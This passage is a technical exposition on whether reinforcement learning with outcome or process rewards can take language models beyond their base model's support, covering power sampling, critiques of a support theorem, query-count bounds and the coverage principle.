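Squaring the probabilities of whole responses makes *a* a more likely opening than *b* because *a* leads to the most likely response. Squaring token probabilities ignores what follows. Tomihari and Sato show that the difference between the two methods depends on how spread out the continuations of each token are. Here, the odds of *a* over *b* are three times higher under the first method. A model that sharpens whole responses can therefore make an unlikely token the most likely one, which low temperature never does. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) find in *Sample Where You Struggle* that the power distribution differs from the base model mainly at a few positions where the next token is uncertain.

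Computing the power distribution exactly would require a sum over all possible responses. Karan and Du approximate it by repeated revision. Their algorithm picks a random position in a draft, has the base model rewrite everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version according to how likely both versions are. The draft grows in blocks of 192 tokens, with ten revisions per block in their cost estimate, and generation takes about nine times as many tokens as usual. They compared the method, with α = 4, with a model trained by GRPO on mathematics problems. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent correct on the first attempt:

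| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On the mathematics problems, sharpening tokens reproduced about two-thirds of GRPO's gain, and sharpening responses reproduced nearly nine-tenths. Neither method required training or a grader. Power sampling also had a higher pass@k than GRPO for every k above 1, and it matched the base model at large k. Its widest lead over GRPO was almost 60 percentage points, in programming with Phi-3.5-mini, partly because GRPO had lowered that model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

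These results show that much of the improvement on such benchmarks is possible without new abilities, but they don't establish that reinforcement learning only sharpens. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, used reinforcement learning both to sharpen three small models and to train them on a task reward. Sharpening produced limited gains on mathematics problems, and adding the task reward produced larger and more stable ones.

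Sharpening helps only where the base model's likelier responses tend to be correct. Suppose that at every step of the ten-step problem, the remaining probability of 0.9 goes to a single wrong token, regardless of the earlier tokens. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses then gives the same result as squaring those of individual tokens, and the probability of each correct token falls from 0.1 to about 0.012. The probability of the whole correct response falls from 10⁻¹⁰ to about 7 × 10⁻²⁰. With a task reward and a penalty coefficient of 0.04, the optimal policy would instead produce that response 88% of the time.

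## The theorem with a minimum probability, and a ten-step counterexample

A claim about what training can achieve in practice needs a threshold, because a softmax model gives every permitted response some probability. Wu and colleagues supply one in Theorem C.3. If supp_ε denotes a model's threshold support among the correct responses to a prompt, the theorem states that

supp_ε(π) ⊆ supp_ε(q),

as long as ε is too small for the samples drawn in training to detect. A correct response that starts at or below ε would then stay there. Unlike the theorem about probability zero, this one has consequences for ordinary language models. The correct response in the ten-step problem starts at one in ten billion, so on this account on-policy training could never make it common.

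The proof's bound on growth becomes useless for long responses, and the proof does not account for how training on one response changes the probabilities of others.

### How the proof limits growth

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, split the policy-gradient update into a positive part, which makes correct samples more likely, and a negative part, which makes incorrect samples less likely. Wu and colleagues use this split to argue that a response with probability below ε will not appear among the correct samples, so the positive part has no term for it. Only the negative part can then change its probability, because when an incorrect token loses probability, the softmax redistributes it to the other tokens.

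Take one position where the model has sampled a wrong token w, and let a be the token that the correct response needs there. In the proof, a step of size η lowers the score of w by ηπ(w)(1 − π(w)) and raises the score of a by ηπ(a)π(w). Token a gains in two ways. Its own score rises by at most ηπ(w), and the total by which the softmax divides shrinks by at most a fraction ηπ(w)². For small steps, Wu and colleagues obtain

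new π(a) / old π(a) ≤ exp(2ηπ(w)) ≤ exp(2η).

As written, their two estimates allow an exponent of up to 3ηπ(w) when w is very likely. But π(a) is at most 1 − π(w), and using this bound brings the factor of 3 back down to 2.

After K steps, the token's probability has grown by a factor of at most exp(2ηK). Over the T tokens of a response, these factors multiply:

π(y) ≤ q(y) exp(2ηTK).

A response whose probability starts at or below ε therefore ends with probability at or below ε exp(2ηTK). Wu and colleagues consider this still negligible and conclude that the response has not entered the trained model's threshold support.

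### Growth over a long response

Suppose that ηK is 0.01. The bound then lets a single token grow by 2%, which is indeed negligible. For a whole response, the allowed growth depends on its length:

| Response length T | Growth the bound allows when ηK = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 times |
| 100 | 7.4 times |
| 1,000 | about 500 million times |
| 10,422 | about 3 × 10⁹⁰ times |

The last length is the average that Wu and colleagues measured for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one of their base models, on five mathematics benchmarks. They give 10⁻⁴ as an example of a cutoff. For a 1,000-token response whose probability starts at this cutoff, the upper bound on its final probability is 48,500, which excludes nothing because no probability exceeds 1.

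The bound is much looser than it needs to be. Under the same update formulas, a token's probability grows by a factor of at most about exp(0.30η) per step, reached when the wrong token has probability 2/3 and the right one has 1/3. Over 1,000 tokens with ηK = 0.01, this gives a factor of at most 19 instead of 500 million. A sharper proof could therefore exclude far more, but the exponent in its bound would still grow with both T and K, and it would still cover only the negative part of the update.

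Wu and colleagues deal with the growth factor by letting ε go to zero. For any fixed T and K, they note, ε exp(2ηTK) goes to zero as well. That is true, but it changes the claim. A cutoff that describes what training can find is a fixed number, set by how many samples the developer draws. For a fixed ε, and granting the proof's other assumptions, the argument supports only

supp_ε(π) ⊆ supp_δ(q), where δ = ε exp(−2ηTK).

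With ε = 10⁻⁴ and 1,000 tokens, δ is about 2 × 10⁻¹³, so the trained model could regularly write responses that the base model would produce about once in five trillion attempts. If ε goes to zero, both threshold supports expand to include every correct response with positive probability, and the theorem becomes the empty strict version again.

Another version of the paper limits growth through the KL divergence from the base model instead of the number of steps. Suppose that this divergence is at most D before an update, and that the update adds no separate exploration. Afterwards, according to that theorem, a response that started below a cutoff τ has a probability of at most

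e^β (τ + √(2D)).

This bound exceeds 1 once D reaches half a nat, whatever β is. Even with β = 1 and a divergence of only 0.01 nats, it allows the probability of a previously negligible response to reach 0.38. In the ten-step problem, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time by reweighting the base model is 20.4 nats away from it, far outside the range where the theorem limits the probability of a response.

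### What rewarded samples do for other responses

The proof starts from the claim that the model will not sample a response with probability below ε as a correct example. This is sound for one particular response but fails for all such responses taken together, because a model rarely gives any single long response a noticeable probability.

If ε is 10⁻⁷ in the earlier case of a million correct solutions with probability 10⁻⁸ each, none of those solutions is in the base model's threshold support. Detecting a response at this cutoff with 95% confidence would take about 30 million samples, so the theorem's condition holds for any ordinary training run. Yet the base model solves the problem once in a hundred attempts, so training has plenty of successes to reinforce. If training raises the success rate from 1% to 100% and keeps the solutions in their original proportions, each solution's probability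 rises to 10⁻⁶, ten times the cutoff, and all million enter the threshold support.

This violates the theorem but shows no new ability, because the base model could already reach the answer. In another version of their paper, Wu and colleagues make a point in the opposite direction to Theorem C.3, noting that the optimum under a KL penalty can bring additional questions above a cutoff.

A response can also gain probability when the model samples a different response, because the two may begin with the same tokens. In a two-token example, the first token is a with probability 0.01 and a single alternative with probability 0.99. After a, the next token is b with probability 0.9 or c with probability 0.1. The model samples (a, b), which earns a reward of 1. Training uses no baseline and takes one small gradient step of size η to increase the log-probability of (a, b).

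At the first position, the score of a rises by 0.99η and that of the alternative falls by the same amount. At the second position, the score of b rises by 0.1η and that of c falls by 0.1η. After the softmax, the log-probabilities change as follows:

| Token or response | Probability before | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.01 | +1.96η |
| b after a | 0.9 | +0.02η |
| c after a | 0.1 | −0.18η |
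| (a, b) | 0.009 | +1.98η |
| (a, c) | 0.001 | +1.78η |

The model never sampled (a, c), and the update lowered the probability of c after a. The probability of (a, c) still rises, because the response begins with a, the rare first token that the reward made more likely. If the model keeps sampling and reinforcing only (a, b) until the probability of a reaches 0.9, the probability of c after a falls to about 0.04. The probability of (a, c) is then 0.036, 36 times its starting value.

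The same thing happens to responses that no training run would sample. If c had a probability of one in a million after a, the probability of (a, c) would rise from 10⁻⁸ to about 9 × 10⁻⁷, crossing a cutoff of 10⁻⁷ without the model ever having generated it. The positive part of the update has no term for (a, c), but its term for a is enough to raise the probability of (a, c).

Shared tokens can also do harm. *ResRL* (2026) notes that correct and incorrect responses overlap, so penalizing an incorrect response also penalizes valid tokens that appear in both. Its proposed method limits each penalty to the part of the incorrect response's internal representation that correct responses do not share.

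The negative part of the update turns out to matter a good deal more than the proof suggests. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems in several ways. In one run, they used only the incorrect samples and discarded every correct one. These are the results on the test problems of the same benchmark, MATH, in percent:

| Training | Solved at the first attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
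|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Correct samples only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Incorrect samples only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| GRPO (both) | 76.3 | 95.5 |

Penalties alone produced nearly all of GRPO's gain in first-attempt accuracy, although no update contained a correct response. Correct responses can therefore become substantially more likely without appearing in the positive part. Zhu and colleagues do not take this as evidence of new abilities. Under their formulas, a penalty raises the score of each other token in proportion to its current probability, so it favours tokens that are already likely. It can even make very rare tokens less likely. If the penalised token has probability 0.3 and one competitor has almost all of the remaining 0.7, the competitor gains so much that every rare token loses a little probability. Penalties on one prompt are thus a poor way to raise a response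 that starts at probability 10⁻¹⁰, and a counterexample with the ten-step problem needs a different mechanism.

### Ten steps that depend on one parameter

The simplest model with parameter sharing has a single parameter θ, which sets the probability of taking any step correctly:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

A task of T steps succeeds with probability p^T, which is also its average outcome reward. Before training, p is 0.1, as in the original ten-step problem.

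To see how fast such a model learns, we can follow its gradient flow, the path that training takes when the steps are very small and each one uses the average over all possible samples. Time here means the total step size so far. The average reward p^T has the slope T p^T (1 − p) with respect to θ, and p itself changes by p(1 − p) per unit of θ. Multiplying the two gives

dp/dt = T p^(T+1) (1 − p)².

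On ten-step tasks, the factor p¹¹ makes the initial speed about 8 × 10⁻¹¹. Integrating the equation shows that p takes about 1.3 × 10⁸ time units to rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and stays below 0.2 for more than 99.8% of that time. Subtracting a baseline does not change the average update, and a real run would do no better, since it would have nothing to reinforce before its first success.

On one-step tasks, the equation becomes dp/dt = p²(1 − p)². Raising p from 0.1 to 0.9 now takes about 27 time units. Successes are easy to find from the start, because 57% of groups of eight samples contain at least one. When p reaches 0.9, the ten-step response has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

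During training, the model never sampled this response or received the ten-step prompt, yet the response's probability grew by a factor of 3.5 billion. The proof treats the response as unaffected because there were no positive or negative samples at any of its positions. The increase refutes Theorem C.3 for any cutoff between 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.35, including cutoffs too small for any feasible number of samples to resolve. The updates are ordinary on-policy policy-gradient updates with an outcome reward, and every rewarded sample at the start of training came from the base model.

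Once single steps are reliable, the long task becomes the better teacher:

| Training | Time | Final p | Ten-step response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step tasks throughout | about 130,000,000 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| One-step tasks throughout | 27 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| One-step tasks to p = 0.9, then ten-step tasks | 39 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| One-step tasks throughout | 121 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The model learns faster from ten-step tasks than from one-step tasks when 10p⁹ is above 1, which happens when p is above about 0.77. A success on a ten-step task is then no longer rare, and it reinforces ten steps at once. For any given p, T p^T is largest when the length T is −1/ln p, which is about 1.4 steps when p is 0.5 and 9.5 steps when p is 0.9. In this setting, the most useful tasks are therefore those the model solves about 37% of the time, whatever p is, and they get longer as the model improves.

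The tasks don't need to be put in order. If half of them have one step and half have ten, the one-step tasks alone would bring p to 0.9 within 53 time units, and the ten-step tasks can only speed this up.

In this example, every step had a probability of 0.1 after every prefix, so it does not refute a token-level claim with a cutoff of 0.01. Starting p at 0.001 refutes that claim too. One-step training then raises p to 0.9 in about 1,030 time units. By that time, at the later positions of the ten-step response, a token that started below the cutoff is the most likely one, although the model never sampled it after those prefixes.

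### Ten steps that depend on ten parameters

Suppose each position now has its own parameter, so that θ₁ sets the probability of the first step, θ₂ sets that of the second step after a correct first one, and so on. All ten probabilities start at 0.1, so the base model's distribution over responses is the same as before. One-step tasks again raise the first probability from 0.1 to 0.9 in 27 time units, but they leave the other nine at 0.1. The ten-step response ends with a probability of 0.9 × 10⁻⁹, which is nine times its starting value but still far too low for sampling to find it in practice.

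Training on the ten-step task alone is also slower. Each success now adds to ten separate parameters instead of adding ten times to the same one, so reaching 0.9 at every position takes about 1.3 billion time units. With separate parameters, Theorem C.3 is much closer to the truth, because the model would have to write nine correct steps before it could learn anything about the tenth, and it does so once in a billion attempts.

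The two models start with identical probabilities for every token and every response, and both train on the same one-step tasks. After training, one solves the ten-step problem a third of the time and the other almost never does. The base model's probabilities therefore can't be enough to predict this difference. Whether a response can leave the base model's threshold support depends on how the network's parameters link different prefixes.

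Real networks fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that a fixed share of every change to the first step's score carries over to the scores of the other nine. When practice has brought the first step from 0.1 to 0.9, the results are:

| Share carried over | Each later step | Ten-step response | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.0000000009 | about 1.1 billion |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.0000034 | about 290,000 |
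| 50% | 0.50 | 0.0018 | about 570 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.068 | about 15 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.35 | about 3 |

A share of one half is enough for a response that nobody would otherwise see to appear once every few hundred attempts. Training with the outcome reward on the ten-step task can then reinforce those successes and raise the response's probability the rest of the way.

Without any carry-over, the model can still learn the chain if training includes every length in between. Training starts with one-step tasks, moves to two-step tasks until the second step reaches a probability of 0.9, and continues this way up to ten steps. At each stage, the model gets through the earlier steps often enough to reach the new one. Even in the final stage, it completes the first nine at least 39% of the time. The whole sequence takes less than 450 time units, compared with 1.3 billion for training on the ten-step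 task alone. However, the model has to learn each step again in its new place and sample every stage's solution before moving on.

A process reward has the same effect without any shorter tasks. Its expected total is the chance of getting the first step right, plus the chance of getting the first two right, and so on up to all ten. This is the sum of the success rates on tasks of one to ten steps, so training on the ten-step task with this reward amounts to training on all ten lengths at once.

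### A known step and a likely step

People who say that a model "already knows the steps" usually mean that it performs each step correctly when prompted for that step alone. The probability of a chain depends on the probability of each step given the prompt for the whole task and all the previous steps, which can differ widely from the step's probability in isolation. Suppose that a base model performs each of ten operations correctly 99% of the time in isolation. If it did equally well inside a chain, it would solve the ten-step task about 90% of the time and need no training. If it instead solves the task once in ten billion attempts, the geometric mean of the step probabilities inside the chain is only 0.1.

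More practice on isolated steps would barely improve such a model. At a 99% success rate, the average push on the score is p(1 − p), or about 0.01, compared with 0.09 at 10% and 0.25 at 50%. Even if all of the resulting change carried over to the chain, the effect would be small. The model needs tasks of at least two steps to learn much, because its weakness is in choosing the right step after another one.

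*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation mathematically. The prompt gives a starting state and a list of L operations, and the model has to apply the operations in order, writing down each new state. The model is a small transformer with two layers. One layer carries out any single operation perfectly and stays frozen during training. The other, an attention layer, has to learn to select the right operation from the list at each step.

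As a rough illustration, a model that picked at random among ten listed operations would be right one time in ten at each step, and would complete the ten-step chain with probability 10⁻¹⁰. The low probability would come entirely from choosing the operations, since the model has mastered each of them.

Huang and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training with only an outcome reward learns short chains. They also show that, beyond a critical chain length, the gradient at the start of training is exponentially small, so a model that begins close to random choice gets almost no learning signal. They assume that applying the operations in a wrong order almost never leads to the right final state, so a correct answer is good evidence of a correct chain. Supervised training on worked solutions avoids this barrier because it gives feedback on every intermediate state.

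Mixing lengths removes the barrier for the outcome reward as well. The attention layer uses the same weights for all steps, and short and long problems draw their position labels from the same pool, so a pairing the layer learns on a short problem also works on a longer one. When each length is at most a constant multiple of the previous one, the shorter tasks keep supplying a gradient until the next length becomes learnable. With large jumps between lengths, progress stops for long periods and then resumes abruptly. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a model to multiply numbers of different sizes. The model progressed steadily from short numbers to long ones when the sizes increased gradually, but when they were widely spaced, progress on the longer numbers stalled, in some runs permanently.

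These proofs assume a link between short and long tasks that may be much weaker in an actual language model. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compared training on single operations with training on tasks that combine them, using GRPO with an outcome reward and the same number of training steps for both. Training on single operations often improved those operations but did not reliably improve the combined tasks. This would happen if improvement on an operation in isolation carried over only slightly to the same operation inside a chain.

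## How many reward queries it takes to go beyond the base model

Whether practice on short tasks helps with long ones depends on how a network's parameters link them. For the worst case, where those links give no help, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu count the reward queries that training needs. Each query is one request to the grader for a score. They look at prompts where the base model's probability of writing the correct response is exponentially small in the response length T. With a vocabulary of V tokens, learning such a response can take up to about Vᵀ queries with an outcome reward, while about T × V are enough with a process reward. For a vocabulary of 32 tokens and a response of 128 tokens, these numbers are about 5 × 10¹⁹² and 4,096.

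This version of the claim allows training to leave the base model's threshold support, but doing so may take more reward queries than is feasible.

### One correct response and a margin

The model in this analysis samples each token from a softmax over scores. A fixed function φ turns the prompt, the prefix and a candidate token into a list of numbers, called features. The token's score is the inner product of these features with a weight vector w. Training changes only w, which is like training only the final layer of a transformer.

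The task must have a single correct response per prompt and satisfy a margin condition. The condition requires that some weight vector w* of length 1 score the correct next token at least γ higher than every other token whenever the prefix is correct. The features have length at most 1.

This condition guarantees that the model can represent a nearly perfect solution, so the only difficulty is finding the weights. Multiplying w* by R multiplies every gap between scores by R, so each wrong token is at most e^(−Rγ) times as likely as the right one. With V = 32, T = 128 and γ = 0.1, setting R = 130 gives every correct response a probability above 0.99.

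Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu point out that trying to learn w* from only the first token of each response can fail, because many weight vectors may pick the right first token, and some of them are useless for later tokens.

### The likelihood quantile at two levels

The cost of training depends on how the base model's probabilities vary across prompts. The likelihood quantile summarises this. For a fraction f of prompts,

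Q(f) = the largest α such that at most a fraction f of prompts have q(correct response) below α.

Suppose the base model writes the correct response with probability 0.2 on 90% of prompts and 10⁻³⁰ on the other 10%. Then Q(0.05) is 10⁻³⁰, but Q(0.15) is 0.2 because the hardest 15% of prompts include some where the probability is 0.2.

The token-level quantile, written Q_tok(f) here, replaces the probability of each prompt's correct response with the probability of that response's least likely token. Each token's probability is the one the base model assigns it given the correct tokens before it. A uniform model has a token-level quantile of 1/V at any response length, while its likelihood quantile is V⁻ᵀ.

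Q_tok(f) is always at least Q(f), but it can be high even when Q(f) is tiny. For example, if each of the 128 correct tokens in a response has probability 0.5, the whole response has probability 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

### The cost with an outcome reward

With a reward of 0 or 1 and no baseline, an incorrect response produces no update, and a correct response produces the same update as supervised training on that response. Training in this setting therefore amounts to searching for correct responses and doing supervised learning on those it finds.

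Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu draw the search's responses from an equal mixture of the base model and a uniform model. The base model stays fixed and only supplies samples, so the trained model can start with all its weights at zero. The uniform half ensures that every response has a probability of at least V⁻ᵀ/2, including any that the base model makes less likely than uniform sampling would.

In the more efficient of their two algorithms, the current model first attempts the prompt. If it fails, the algorithm draws up to m responses from the mixture and stops at the first success. Here m is 1/Q(f) or Vᵀ, whichever is smaller. To bring the average error down to f, the algorithm needs about

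(m + 1/f) / γ²

reward queries, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The first term comes from the searches. A model of this kind makes only about 1/γ² mistakes before it has learned the task, apart from those on prompts where the search itself is likely to fail, and each mistake sets off a search of at most m queries. The second term counts the prompts, about 1/(γ²f) of them, each of which needs at least one query.

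In the example with two kinds of prompts, reaching an error of 15% requires searches of about five queries each. Reaching 5% requires solving some of the prompts that the base model solves with probability 10⁻³⁰, and the bound on each search rises to 10³⁰ queries. Training can use few queries to remove the errors on prompts that the base model sometimes solves, and then it may stall.

Ordinary training omits the uniform half of the mixture and samples only from the current model. For this case, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove a weaker guarantee. If the base model's average probability of a correct response is 0.3, the trained model becomes nearly certain of the correct response on at least about 30% of prompts. The number of updates needed grows only in proportion to T. The proof bounds the sum of −p log p over training, where p is the current probability of the correct response. Since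 −p log p is small only when p is near 0 or 1, p must be near one of these extremes for most prompts at a typical moment late in training. With small enough steps, the average of p hardly falls below its starting value, so p must be near 1 for at least about 30% of prompts. The proposition does not specify which prompts these are or rule out improvement on the others.

### The cost with a process reward

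With a process reward, the grader can check whether each prefix of a response is correct. The algorithm again starts by sampling a complete response from the current model. If that response contains a mistake, the algorithm builds a new one token by token. At each position it draws a token from a half-uniform mixture, uses the grader to check whether the prefix is still correct, and draws again if it isn't. This makes the search easier because the algorithm can find each correct token separately instead of having to guess the whole response at once.

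Even if the base model is no help, each draw finds the right token with probability at least 1/(2V). For V = 32 and T = 128, the algorithm allows about 375 draws per position. It then misses any given token with a probability of at most about 0.003, and finds the entire response at least 63% of the time. The total number of queries is about

(T × min(1/Q_tok(f), V) + 1/f) / γ²,

again without constants and logarithmic factors. The response length now multiplies the cost instead of appearing in an exponent.

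The table compares the leading terms, before division by γ², for 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 32. It assumes that the base model gives every correct token the same probability on every prompt.

| Base model's probability of each correct token | Outcome reward: 1/Q | Process reward: T/Q_tok |
|---|---|---|
| 1/32 (uniform guessing) | 5 × 10¹⁹² | 4,096 |
| 0.5 | 3 × 10³⁸ | 256 |
| 0.9 | about 720,000 | 142 |
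| 0.99 | about 4 | 129 |

The advantage of process rewards shrinks as the base model becomes more likely to get each token right. When that probability is 0.9, process rewards still reduce the number of reward queries by a factor of about 5,000. At 0.99, whole responses succeed so often that checking every token takes more queries than checking only whole responses.

Process rewards can also reduce the number of worked examples needed. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu consider a special case in which all tokens of a response are equally hard. Supervised training with a constant step size is then guaranteed to reach an error of f with about T/(γ²f) examples. If training with process rewards follows, about 1/(γ²f) examples are enough, and the number of reward queries no longer depends on the vocabulary size. Supervised training alone needs about the same number of examples as this combination if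 its step size adapts to the gradient.

The process reward in these theorems is very informative. There is only one correct response, so a grader that confirms every correct prefix reveals it one token at a time, and blind guessing would find it within a few thousand queries. A real mathematics problem has many valid solutions, and judging whether an unfinished one can still succeed may be as hard as solving the problem. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how a model could learn such a reward. In practice, partial credit is usually cruder, such as the share of tests that a program passes.

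### The lower bounds

The query counts so far are upper bounds, so a better algorithm might need fewer queries. For outcome rewards, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that no algorithm can do so on every task. For any algorithm that can sample from the base model and choose which responses to submit, there is a task that requires about 1/(γ²Q(f)) queries, up to logarithmic factors.

The proof uses a task with a limited number of prompts, some easy and some hard. For each hard prompt, the correct response is chosen at random from all Vᵀ sequences, and the base model guesses uniformly among them. The features that distinguish correct from incorrect responses to one prompt are orthogonal to those for every other prompt, so solving one doesn't help with another. The algorithm therefore has to find each hard response by elimination, and it must try about half of all Vᵀ sequences to be right half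 the time.

This construction also explains the factor 1/γ². A weight vector of length 1 can have a margin of only γ in each of about 1/γ² unrelated directions. Tasks with a large margin therefore cannot contain many unrelated parts. The theorem covers margins below 1/T.

Better pre-training does not remove the obstacle in general. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that if a base model of this linear kind has learned from fewer than about 1/(γ²f) worked examples, its likelihood quantile Q(f) on some task is no better than V⁻ᵀ. With substantially more examples, supervised training already brings the error down to about f. In the worst case, outcome rewards add little, because either the base model has nearly reached the target error or searching for the remaining responses can take exponentially many queries.

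In the task used for this second proof, the correct response is one of two fixed tokens repeated T times. The features fix every other token's score at the average of these two tokens' scores, so the model cannot give both candidate responses a probability above V⁻ᵀ. On prompts it has not seen, it favours the wrong candidate at least half the time. But an algorithm given the two candidates would need at most two queries. The quantile measures how hard a response is to find by sampling from the base model, and another search method may need far fewer queries.

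### Why easier prompts can still help

The lower bounds assume that the base model and the prompt distribution are fixed. The algorithm trains on prompts from the same distribution it will be tested on, and it cannot request others. The hard task for outcome rewards includes easy prompts, on which the base model may succeed up to half the time, but these don't help because the construction makes the features for each prompt's answer unrelated to those for the others.

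The situation changes when prompts share weights. The ten-step problem with a single parameter fits the same setting if each step is a choice among ten tokens, with a feature of 1 for the right token and 0 for the others. It then satisfies the margin condition with γ = 1. With a weight of zero, the model guesses uniformly, picking each token with probability 0.1, so the ten-step response is off support by Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's definition.

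Suppose half of the prompts require one step and half require ten. For any f below one half, Q(f) is 10⁻¹⁰, so the upper bound for outcome rewards is around ten billion queries. That many queries suffice, but far fewer are needed, because practice on the one-step prompts alone can make the ten-step response common. The lower bound does not apply, because the margin is too large for a task made of unrelated parts. The likelihood quantile measures how well the base model does on each prompt, but not how much practice on one prompt helps with another.

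### Experiments with a small model and with Qwen3

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu tested their account on a synthetic task with a vocabulary of 32 tokens and responses 128 tokens long. The prompts formed 32 tight clusters, and the correct token at each position depended on the prompt and the previous token. They trained a linear model with 1,000 supervised steps and then 4,000 steps of on-policy policy gradient, using 1,024 fresh prompts per step. One run used outcome rewards and another used process rewards, both without the special search algorithms.

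The base model's probability of the correct response was below 10⁻¹² for 4 of the 32 cluster centres. In the run with outcome rewards, this probability stayed near zero for all four, and the error on new prompts levelled off. The average probability over the four rose in the run with process rewards, and the error on new prompts kept falling.

A run of this size samples about 128,000 responses per cluster. At a success probability below 10⁻¹², the chance of even one success in a cluster is less than one in seven million. The four clusters could therefore improve under outcome rewards only if training on the other 28 helped them. The clusters shared the weights that link one token to the next. But their centres were at right angles to one another, so the weights that link a prompt to its tokens were almost separate for each cluster. The experiment was therefore close to the theory's worst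 case and gives little evidence about what happens when prompts have more in common.

The cutoff of 10⁻¹² is also far above the probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁹³ that uniform guessing would give. A 128-token response has a probability of 10⁻¹² if each token has a probability of about 0.81, so a prompt can fall below the cutoff even though the base model gets most individual tokens right. On such a prompt, process rewards can reinforce the correct opening tokens of most responses, while outcome rewards almost never find a correct response to reinforce.

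For a realistic comparison, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu used two language models, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-8B, which has had further training for reasoning. They sampled 64 responses to each of 500 mathematics problems and used the share of correct responses as the likelihood. Qwen3-8B had the higher quantile curve over most of the range, but both curves were at zero on the hardest fraction of problems.

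They read this as a sign that the further training did not extend the model's support, but the evidence for that is weak. Zero successes in 64 samples is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success probability as high as 4.6%, so a training run that samples more often could solve many of these problems. Each curve also ranks the problems by that model's own results, so the two models may have failed on different problems. Finally, the comparison does not isolate the effect of outcome rewards from the rest of Qwen3-8B's further training.

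### Whether pre-training covers whole responses

If the number of reward queries depends on how likely the base model is to produce particular whole responses, it matters how pre-training, which works on one token at a time, affects that likelihood. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied when next-token prediction makes good whole responses likely enough to sample.

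They measure this with the coverage profile. Let D be the distribution that produced the training data. Then

Cov_k = the probability that a response y drawn from D has D(y)/q(y) ≥ k.

This is the share of the data's responses that are at least k times less likely under the base model than under the data distribution. If every prompt has a single correct response and the data always contain it, Cov_k is the share of prompts where the base model gives that response probability at most 1/k. In that case, the coverage profile and the likelihood quantile contain the same information, because the profile maps a number of samples to a fraction of prompts and the quantile does the reverse.

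Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-k sampling, which draws k responses and keeps the one with the highest score. They don't claim that it is necessary for reinforcement learning, and write that the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning are unclear. One reason for that caution is the case of easier prompts with shared weights.

The usual measure of pre-training says little about coverage. A model's KL divergence from the data is the sum of its token-level divergences, so it tends to grow with length. Chen and colleagues show that

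Cov_k ≤ KL / log(k/e).

Suppose a model is only 0.01 nats away from the data per token, which adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. To guarantee that the model covers 90% of responses, the formula requires a k of about 10⁴⁴. A bound on token-level divergence alone cannot give a much better guarantee, because some models with small token-level errors cover whole responses this badly.

Models trained by next-token prediction do much better than this in theory. Training maximizes the total log-probability of the examples, and a model that makes an example k times rarer than the data distribution does loses log k on that example. A model that did this for many examples would have a lower total than one that covered them, so training would not select it. For a linear model with few parameters, Chen and colleagues prove that the uncovered share shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the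 number of examples, and depends on response length only through logarithms. They call this the coverage principle.

It works because coverage doesn't depend on how badly a model fails on a rare response. Suppose a response appears once in 1,000 examples on average, and the model is trained on 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that the response isn't among them, in which case a model that copies the observed frequencies gives it probability zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, but the model misses only 0.1% of the data.

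Chen and colleagues saw the same contrast when they trained models on a graph reasoning task. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to response length, but the final coverage did not depend on length. During training, coverage sometimes got worse even as KL divergence improved. For large k, coverage predicted pass@k better than KL divergence did.

The result has limits even for linear models. When the number of parameters is very large, the bound depends on how much each token varies given its prefix, summed over the response. This sum is small if only a few tokens are uncertain, but it can grow with length. Plain gradient descent with a constant step size can also lose coverage on long responses. Chen and colleagues show that normalising the gradients fixes this, and Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's adaptive step size has a similar effect.

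The coverage principle and the lower bounds concern different parts of the prompt distribution. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's setting, with γ = 0.1 and n = 10⁶ worked examples, pre-training leaves an error of roughly 1/(γ²n), or one prompt in 10,000, ignoring logarithmic factors. The model can write whole correct responses of any length to nearly all the other prompts, but on that one in 10,000, its probability of a correct response may be as low as V⁻ᵀ.

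Good coverage also depends on what the data contain. Chen and colleagues assume that successful responses have a reasonable probability under the data distribution, and that pre-training and later training draw prompts from the same distribution. Then, if the data cover a task, the base model can too. The theorem does not apply to a chain of known steps that the data never combine, because the data do not cover that chain.

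### Paying for samples instead of scores

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu count how many times an algorithm queries the grader for a score. This number can be very different from the number of responses the algorithm draws from the model. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) counts the two separately for training with a KL penalty.

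They measure the base model by its coverage coefficient, the largest value of π*(y)/q(y) over all prompts and responses, where π* is the optimum under the penalty. This is roughly the number of samples the base model needs to produce a good response. For the ten-step problem with a penalty coefficient of 0.04, it is about nine billion.

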